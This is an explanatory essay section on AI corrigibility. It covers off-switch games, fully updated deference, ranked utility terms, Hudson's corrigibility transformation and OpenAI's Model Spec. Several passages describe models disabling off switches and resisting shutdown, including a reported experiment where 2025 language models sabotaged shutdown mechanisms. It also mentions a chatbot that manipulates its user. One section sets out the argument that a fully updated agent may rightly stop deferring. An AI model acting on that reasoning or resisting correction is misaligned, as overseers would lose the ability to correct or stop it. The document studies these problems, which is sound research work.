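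The original theorem still holds as a special case. Always deferring is optimal if the assistant observes nothing relevant that the person doesn't already know. If instead the person observes nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't know, the assistant never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, sensible precautions can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also reduce deference. But if it can report everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again.

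In these examples, less deference makes the person better off as measured by the reward the two players share. But the paper warns that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. In that case, the rise from 1 to 1.75 would be a gain in proxy reward, and she would have lost a chance to stop an action whose harm the proxy omits.

The paper also considers a person who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving her more information can then lower the shared payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

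### When the prior leaves out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot correctly considers both equally likely. In one robot out of ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

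| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, reward with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct reward needs the person's order to learn $\theta$, which determines the best action. A robot with the sign error prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing she says can change its choice, even though it is still uncertain about her reward. One game in 20 ends with a loss of 50, and even if every other game goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

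Adding an off switch that the robot can use after choosing the risky action does not help. The faulty robot expects to gain 2 or 54 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so it ignores an order to stop. Carey found that hard-coding obedience raised the average to 0.9, but only while the robot could not avoid situations in which someone could switch it off.

This is a case of misspecification, in which the truth lies outside the hypotheses the robot considers. The wrong sign appears in every hypothesis, like an error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble, so it causes no disagreement that could make the robot cautious. The theorem does not apply because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are accurate.

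People want an off switch for cases in which something else has gone wrong. In Carey's game, the same error makes the robot dangerous and leads it to ignore the switch. So it is not enough for a defender of assistance games to reply that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly.

### Obeying orders with an imperfect model

A robot with an imperfect model of a person might do better by simply following her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this possibility in a game where a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives an order each round. The robot infers her reward from all her orders so far, then either obeys the latest one or does something else.

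If the robot's model is right, a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly. It does better whenever she is not perfectly rational, because it can recognise an order that conflicts with what her other orders reveal about her wishes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows her orders only when they call for the best action.

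Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with wrong models. The robot's reward function was a weighted sum of features, and they removed some features or added irrelevant ones. A robot with extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still did better than if it had obeyed blindly. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than if it had followed every order.

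For example, suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the person orders the middle one because of something the robot does not represent. No pair of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will never choose it, however many times she orders it.

They also tested a wrong belief about how reliable the person is. A robot that acts on the single most likely set of weights makes the same choices whatever reliability it assumes, because a wrong assumption only multiplies all the weights by the same number. A robot that keeps a full posterior can make different choices, because the assumed reliability determines how far the person's orders outweigh its prior. This is a problem for the off-switch argument, which depends on the robot keeping a posterior.

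Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order were the only evidence it had. A robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If the check often fails, the robot is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and no worse when none were missing.

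The check cannot detect every kind of error. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and which performs the bad one whenever it tries to perform either. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check, but afterwards it always performs the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

### Why observation cannot separate values from mistakes

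Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching people for longer is not enough to correct a robot's wrong model of them. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The robot sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

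Very different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour:

- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.
- She is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option, and her reward is the reverse of that.
- She has no preferences at all, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

The proof assumes that the robot already knows how the human would act in every situation, so more observation cannot help. Without some assumption about the human's rationality, any reward function is consistent with their behavior.

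Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The three pairs above need little more description than the behaviour itself, so they come out simpler than a realistic account of a person's values and biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the realistic account produces a pair about as simple as the original but with the opposite values. (The argument depends on a reasonable choice of language for measuring simplicity, because a contrived one could make any pair look simple.)

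The robot with the off switch faces the same ambiguity. It gives its action a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, proposes it, and the person presses the switch. What the robot should conclude depends on how often it thinks she is wrong:

| Assumed error rate | Chance of harm after she presses the switch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% |

How often she presses the switch is not enough to determine how many proposals are harmful or how often she errs. She would stop 26 per cent of proposals if 20 per cent were harmful and she erred 10 per cent of the time, but also if 80 per cent were harmful and she erred 90 per cent of the time.

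Economists have found similar limits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a researcher cannot infer a person's rewards, beliefs about the world and how much she discounts the future from her choices alone, without restricting what these could be. The restrictions also need to be accurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

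Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply normative assumptions, which concern what people value or how they err, because observation cannot provide them. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. An assistance game builds these assumptions into its model of the person, so an error in them affects everything the robot learns.

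### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even a robot that learns well from people may stop deferring to them. The problem of fully updated deference comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is an objection to the assistance games developed by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument has five steps:

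1. An uncertain agent defers because people's decisions contain information about the reward that it lacks.
2. It can also get that information while it keeps running, by watching people, questioning them or studying them in some other way.
3. A capable agent that has the information can earn more of the reward than people would earn without it.
4. At some point, it expects no further evidence worth collecting. Any uncertainty that remains averages out, and it acts as if it were certain of the average reward.
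5. It can foresee this point, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

The conclusion is that an agent uncertain about human values is no more willing to accept correction than one with a fixed reward, namely the reward its prior will lead it to after it has seen all the evidence. If that reward is wrong, people cannot correct it.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an agent that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its alarmed programmer reaches for the off switch, so the agent rules out blue paperclips. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so that guessing between the other two is worth 0.5. If the agent thinks people would achieve 0.6 by themselves, it prefers shutting down to guessing. But it prefers staying on to find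 out which product people want and then making it, which is worth 1. If people want none of the three, the agent never finds out, because it assigned that possibility zero probability.

#### How learning lowers the limit

The same thing happens to the robot whose action gains 10 or loses 20. Let $h$ be the probability it gives to harm and $e$ the person's error rate. Waiting is worth $10(1-h)(1-e) - 20he$, and acting is worth $10(1-h) - 20h$. The robot defers as long as waiting is worth more, which means

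$$e < \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

| Chance of harm | Advantage of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which deference stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

As the robot learns, it keeps deferring to a person who errs 5 per cent of the time until the chance of harm falls below about 2.6 per cent. It then stops, although she is no less reliable than before, because it has learned enough that her mistakes now outweigh its own, according to its model.

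The numbers also illustrate the fifth step, resisting in advance. Suppose the robot still gives harm a 20 per cent chance, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring to her has an expected value of 7.4. If the robot could disable the switch, learn whether the action is harmful without losing any value, and then act only if it is safe, the expected value would be 8. The robot therefore prefers to disable the switch even while it is very unsure whether the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their original paper.

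If the person never erred, deferring would also be worth 8, and the robot would gain nothing by resisting. Russell relies on a similar point in his exchange with Yudkowsky, which Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that staying on to observe people is itself an action, so an uncertain agent would propose it and let them refuse. That follows from the theorem, provided the agent trusts their refusal. An agent that believes people make mistakes, or whose prior makes a correct refusal look like a mistake, could overrule them.

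#### Trying to keep the agent uncertain

An agent has reason to defer to people only if their decisions are informative about the reward. But if it can learn the reward from how people behave, it can eventually do without their approval. It is hard for a designer to prevent this by limiting what the agent learns, because an agent that could learn nothing about the reward from people's behaviour would have no reason to let them decide in the first place.

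Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the doubt that designers would want instead in a corrigible agent, meaning one that readily accepts correction or shutdown. The agent should suspect that its formula for learning values from people is mistaken, and that people need to be able to see and fix the mistake. Adding a second formula and a credence in each does not achieve this, because the agent then averages over the two and carries on. Arbital warns that a sufficiently advanced agent might even take its programmers apart to learn everything about them, then ignore what they wanted to tell it. Nobody has yet expressed the desired doubt mathematically.

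### Does an agent with the right values need correcting?

The simplest reply is that a fully updated agent may be right to stop deferring. If the chance of harm really is 1 per cent and the person errs 5 per cent of the time, then about five out of six times that she pressed the switch, she would be stopping a good action. On this view, requiring such an agent to defer would make her worse off.

The reply depends on the robot's 1 per cent estimate being accurate. If its prior has misled it and the true chance of harm is still 20 per cent, acting alone is worth 4 on average, while deferring would have been worth 7.4. The robot cannot tell whether its estimate is accurate, because either way it has seen all the evidence and believes the risk is 1 per cent.

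Even an agent with the right values might not leave people in control. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes an agent that follows people's shutdown instructions from one that shuts down whenever that would be better for them. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It can still shut down at the right times if it has worked out what the user values.

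Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how wrong the agent's final beliefs could be. Russell objected that an agent would become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had given every better reward a prior probability of zero. He added that if the agent ended up maximising something 0.1 per cent different from human values, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. He also argued that the agent would stop investigating once more evidence was not worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

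The evidence from small models supports Yudkowsky's concern but not his confidence. When Carey's programmer changed one character, the reward for the worst outcome went from −50 to 54. Skalse and Abate's result also suggests that a slightly wrong model of people can produce a badly wrong reward. But neither result shows that every learning rule would end in disaster. A prior with many extra features is also less likely to exclude the truth than the three-product prior in the example.

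### Is uncertainty to blame?

Some defenders argue that harmful refusals to shut down come from a wrong prior or bad reasoning, not from uncertainty itself. If the prior includes people's true values and the agent reasons well, they argue, it will refuse shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for those people. Competition could make the reasoning worse, because developers may select systems more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs. Wrong priors and bad reasoning would endanger other approaches to AI safety too.

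This diagnosis seems correct, but it supports the critics' main objection. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could write a learning procedure that reaches the right values, even with unlimited data. They wanted a system that people could still correct if the procedure failed. If the system keeps deferring only when the procedure works, uncertainty does not remove the need to solve value learning. A designer with a reliable procedure could also run it in a weaker system and inspect what it learned before giving the result to a powerful agent.

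Uncertainty could still be useful for a time, because present assistants have much to learn about what each user wants. Deference that comes from this ignorance may last long enough for researchers to improve their models of people. Uncertainty helps least with the most extreme dangers. A capable system would already know that people want to survive, so if it threatened them, ignorance of their wishes would probably not be the reason.

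### Keeping some doubt permanently

A designer could stop the robot's credences from falling below some minimum. If the robot always assigned harm a probability of at least 5 per cent, it would go on deferring to anyone who erred less than 9.5 per cent of the time, however much evidence it had. But if the action were always safe, a person who erred 5 per cent of the time would block one good action in 20, losing an average of 0.5 per action for as long as the robot operates.

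A minimum credence protects against evidence that misleads the agent about hypotheses on its list, but not against the omission of a hypothesis from that list. Carey's faulty robot already gives each value of $\theta$ a credence of 50 per cent and still takes the risky action, so a minimum of 5 or even 50 per cent would not change what it does.

### Treating objections as a sign of a missing hypothesis

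Others hold that indefinite deference is irrational. If someone kept changing their instructions without good reason, a rational agent would eventually have grounds to think them confused, and it would be strange to require the agent never to notice. On this view, an agent is corrigible enough for people's needs if it keeps responding to good reasons for correction.

One version of this reply accounts for misspecification. Suppose a fully updated agent sees frightened people trying to shut it down, an event to which its hypotheses gave a one-in-a-billion chance. It should suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list and start looking for new ones. Bayes' rule does not provide this step because it cannot add hypotheses. Milli and colleagues designed a simple version of this check, in which the robot keeps obeying if its model often fails to explain the first orders it receives.

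This reply holds up better than the others when the prior is wrong, but it works only if the agent is surprised. An agent convinced that a user loves vanilla ice cream might attribute the user's plea for chocolate to a bias against admitting to preferring vanilla. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an agent with a flexible enough theory of human error can explain away any objection.

A designer could limit how much error the robot may attribute to people. Suppose the robot initially puts the chance that the action is harmful at 1 per cent and must assume that each person errs at most 10 per cent of the time. One objection raises the chance of harm to about 8 per cent, and the robot still expects the action to do good. A second, independent objection raises it to 45 per cent, so the action's expected value is −3.5 and the robot stops. If the robot had started with a one-in-a-billion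 chance of harm, it would take ten independent objections to stop it. The robot would have to believe that the objections were independent, and it would also stop if all ten people were mistaken.

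## Writing deference into the objective separately

All the repairs above leave a robot's obedience dependent on what it believes about people. A designer can instead reward the robot directly for deferring, so that it accepts correction whatever it believes about values. This reward is hard to design. If it is too small, a valuable task will outweigh it, and if the robot earns it by being corrected, the robot has a reason to provoke corrections.

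### Ranked utility terms

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a corrigible agent. It should shut down when asked, should not prevent people from pressing the button, should not try to get the button pressed, should ensure that any agents it creates are corrigible too, and should otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to meet them by splitting the agent's utility into five terms:

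| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| $U_2$, access to the switch | Minus any change the agent causes in the chance that the off switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, low impact | Minus the average change the agent causes in a set of other measures, from −1 to 0 |
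| $U_5$, task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

For $U_2$ and $U_4$, the comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. One of the measures in $U_4$ can be whether the agent's own values stay the same. The agent maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights that decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. To make it always wait, the first weight must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

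The condition holds exactly when the lower bound on the value of waiting exceeds the upper bound on the value of acting alone. Waiting is worth at least $\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - B\alpha_5$, even if the agent lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Acting alone is worth at most $-\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 + B\alpha_5$.

For the robot whose action gains 10 or loses 20, $B$ is 20, and weights of 200, 150, 110, 100 and 1 are enough. Waiting is then worth at least −30 and acting alone at most −70. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this one waits even for someone who decides by tossing a coin. It estimates that acting would earn 2 more task points than waiting, but waiting adds 400 points for deference.

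Nayebi proves that, with similar gaps between the other weights, every optimal policy in a one-round game waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. The theorem holds regardless of what the person and the agent each know. In the earlier example of an assistant that deletes files, always asking lowered the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's agent can also send messages, and it chooses the truthful one that best serves the task. If it can tell the person which operating system its code suits, she approves only code that works, and the average rises to 2.

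#### Corrigible but not beneficial

Nayebi uses two small examples to show that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. In the first, the proposed action always loses the person 2, shutting down loses her 1, and she approves everything. The agent defers perfectly, so she loses 2. In the second, the action always gains her a little, and the agent disables its off switch and takes the action. She benefits, but the agent has violated the requirements for corrigibility.

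Nayebi borrows two assumptions from Carey and Everitt to guarantee that the corrigible agent does no harm on average. Vigilance means that the person stops any action she should expect, given what she knows, to be worse than shutting down. Caution means that shutting down immediately is not harmful on average. This design relies on the person's vigilance instead of the robot's prior, which assistance games rely on.

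#### Learned terms and longer games

A developer would have to learn most of these terms from data, so each would be a proxy. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure in terms of the error in the learned total. In the numerical example, suppose any impact above zero is at least 0.5 and the agent plans perfectly. Even an error of 0.1 in a total that can reach the hundreds then allows a failure probability of up to 5.5 per cent. The bound holds only if the error stays that small in every possible situation, but learned rewards tend to be least accurate in unusual ones.

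The guarantee weakens further over many rounds, because an agent might give up some deference now to gain more later. Each gap must therefore exceed everything that later rounds could add. Raising $\alpha_1$ does not achieve this if a reward one round later counts at least half as much as a reward now, since later rounds include rewards for deference too. The condition on the low-impact term is stricter, because that term has the smallest weight of the four safety terms. It can hold only if a reward one round later counts less than a ninth as much as a reward now. Designers usually want agents to plan much further ahead than that allows. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to limit what later rounds can add.

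Nayebi also proves that no single reward function, summed over time, can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind, where the agent can permanently overwrite its reward with a larger one. Separating the terms does not remove this danger, because their weighted sum is still a single number. The proof for many rounds rules out such an action by assuming that no round's reward exceeds a fixed limit.

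The 2025 version called the framework implementable and suggested signals for each term, such as factual accuracy checks for truthfulness and an ordinary RLHF reward for the task. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a ready solution for current language models.

### Removing the reason to resist an update

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an agent that has any ordinary goal and changes its reward so that the agent gains nothing by resisting an update to that goal. Shutdown counts as one kind of update.

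The method first lets the agent resist without penalty by having it choose, with every action, whether to accept or reject updates. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10, unplugging its off switch subtracts 1, and a person is about to stop it.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
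| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent has no reason to unplug the switch, because it can reject the update for nothing. The transformed goal then removes its reason to reject:

$$R_C(s, a, i) = Q_G(s, a, \text{reject}) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[i = \text{accept}]$$

Here $Q_G(s,a,\text{reject})$ is the total reward the agent predicts it would earn under the original goal $G$ if it took action $a$ and rejected updates. The agent receives this amount whether it accepts or rejects updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ (0.5 in the table) if it accepts. It maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no later rewards to protect. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

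Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. The agent prefers to accept an update even if the predictions are inaccurate, because the same prediction applies to both choices.

In the first of two experiments, an agent in a grid world had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. It could press a button to disable the tile, or ignore the signal. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in the two settings where this tile was active, about as often as the tile sent the signal. All the other kinds of agent accepted it in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, including those that Hudson rewarded for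 shutting down. Agents that could not ignore the signal usually disabled the tile.

In the second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted 97.7 per cent of updates, while ordinary agents accepted 5.1 per cent. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted almost as many as the transformed agents, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them. Hudson leaves tests on language models to future work.

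The transformation does not repair the original goal. An assistant rewarded for users' approval would flatter them just as much after the transformation, though it would accept an update that corrected the flattery. Someone must notice the problem before correcting it, and the transformation gives the assistant no new reason to point it out. The transformation also does not discourage an agent from blocking updates in ways that lose it nothing, so developers would have to ensure that the agent loses something by disrupting the update channel.

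### Utilities that no task can outweigh

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe robot needs two things besides the uncertainty in their signalling game.

The first concerns choices that a person cannot make. RLHF usually forces annotators to pick one of two answers, even when they can't compare them. Someone torn between a frank answer and a kind one might choose differently from one day to the next. She might stay torn even if the frank answer improved slightly, which would not happen if she valued the two equally. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced into such choices looks irrational to the robot. In the off-switch game, a robot that treated her reversals as an error rate of one half would stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore allow incomplete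 preferences, so that she can decline to rank two options.

The second concerns shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent capable enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will act on that preference. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this problem by making the robot prefer to shut down if the person orders it to, and to stay on otherwise.

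Obeying the order must also matter infinitely more than the task. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount will exceed any larger amount, so a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a list of numbers that the robot compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. If obedience comes first and the task second, the robot prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000).

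Nayebi's finite weights keep obedience above the task only while the task reward stays within its limit. In the numerical example, where the limit was 20, the robot would disobey if a faulty proxy scored an action at 1,000. Under the dictionary order it would still obey, because no task reward can outweigh obedience.

But an infinite priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot could raise its chance of hearing a shutdown order by one in a million if it stood beside its operator all day. Under a strict ranking, that improvement outweighs the entire task, so the robot never starts work. An absolute ban on lying caused the same problem for expected choiceworthiness. With Nayebi's weights, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 400 points lowers the expected score by only 0.0004 points, which the task easily outweighs.

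### Deference written in words

Companies already tell language models in plain words which instructions take priority, but the models do not always comply. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a series of tasks and warned that it would be shut down when it started the next task. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

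On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The update also revises the chain of command, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), determines which instructions apply and how a model should resolve conflicts between them.

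OpenAI's new Model Spec handles uncertainty about a user's wishes much as an assistance game would. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that GPT should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. If a user might regret sending an angry email, GPT can raise the possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

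A fully updated agent in an assistance game would not observe that limit. It would refuse to send the email if it were confident enough that the user would regret it. The Spec justifies the limit by appealing to human agency, which a model undermines if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" or what future society should choose. Choices about future society include moral questions as well as personal tastes. The appeal to agency would apply equally to a model that knew the right answer, so this part of the Spec does not derive deference from uncertainty.

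According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a separate new section of the Model Spec on oversight requires models to stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should report signs of misalignment and any disagreement with decisions people have made. A model can therefore express doubts about an order, but those doubts do not entitle it to resist.

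Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Both companies describe the behaviour they want in prose. The Spec addresses uncertainty through advice and worked examples, with no credences that a developer could inspect or change. How much weight a model gives to a user's possible regret depends on what it learned in training. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

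### A wrong prior or a mistaken person

A fixed rule of deference and deference from uncertainty fail in different circumstances. The table compares the average result of a robot that always waits for the person's decision with that of a robot that has finished learning and puts the chance that its action is harmful at 1 per cent. The second robot acts alone at every error rate in the table.

| True chance of harm | Person's error rate | Always waits | Acts on its own belief |
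|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| 1% | 30% | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 5% | 7.4 | 4 |
| 20% | 50% | 2 | 4 |

When the robot's belief is accurate, the rule lowers the result because the person blocks good actions, and the loss grows as she makes more mistakes. When the belief is wrong but she is reliable, the rule nearly doubles the result. When both are badly wrong, the rule does worse because half of her decisions are mistakes.

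The case for the rule is stronger if the robot can also be wrong about how bad the harm is. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20 per cent and the harm loses 200, but the robot still estimates the loss at 20. Acting alone then averages −32, while waiting for a person who errs 5 per cent of the time averages 5.6. Wrongly blocking an action loses at most the 10 points it would have gained. A fixed rule therefore limits the damage from a bad prior and usually gives up little in return, as long as the person is paying attention.

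The deference rule doesn't protect against a person who wants something harmful, such as hiding a fee from her customers. An assistant uncertain about morality could in principle weigh her request against its other evidence about what is right, but it could then also overrule her when its moral beliefs were wrong.

### Combining the two

A designer can use the robot's uncertainty to determine when it asks a question and a fixed rule to determine what it does when someone tells it to stop. The robot would still act on a bad prior when nobody was watching. If each action had a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 and the person erred 5 per cent of the time, the robot's expected result would lie between 4 and 7.4, depending on how many of its actions she checked in time.

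Uncertainty about its reward would also give a robot a reason to tell a person what she needs to know. If the robot treats her orders as evidence about its reward, it usually gets better evidence when she is well informed. A robot that only follows a rule to obey has no such reason, because its objective doesn't depend on whether her orders are wise.

The designs in this section can be combined with uncertainty over values. Nayebi's task term could be an average over several value hypotheses, as long as each hypothesis kept its scores within the limit $B$. The hypotheses would then affect what the agent proposed, and the ranked terms would make it wait. Hudson's theorem extends to problems with hidden information, provided the agent can observe its own goal. Planning in an assistance game reduces to such a problem, so a transformed assistant should in principle ask the same questions as before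 and also accept an update even when its posterior gave it no reason to.

The experiments described so far tested the two parts separately. Hudson's agents each had one fixed reward, so they had no uncertainty about values. The robots in Benavoli and colleagues' earlier simulations were uncertain about a person's preferences, but no shutdown order took priority over their task.
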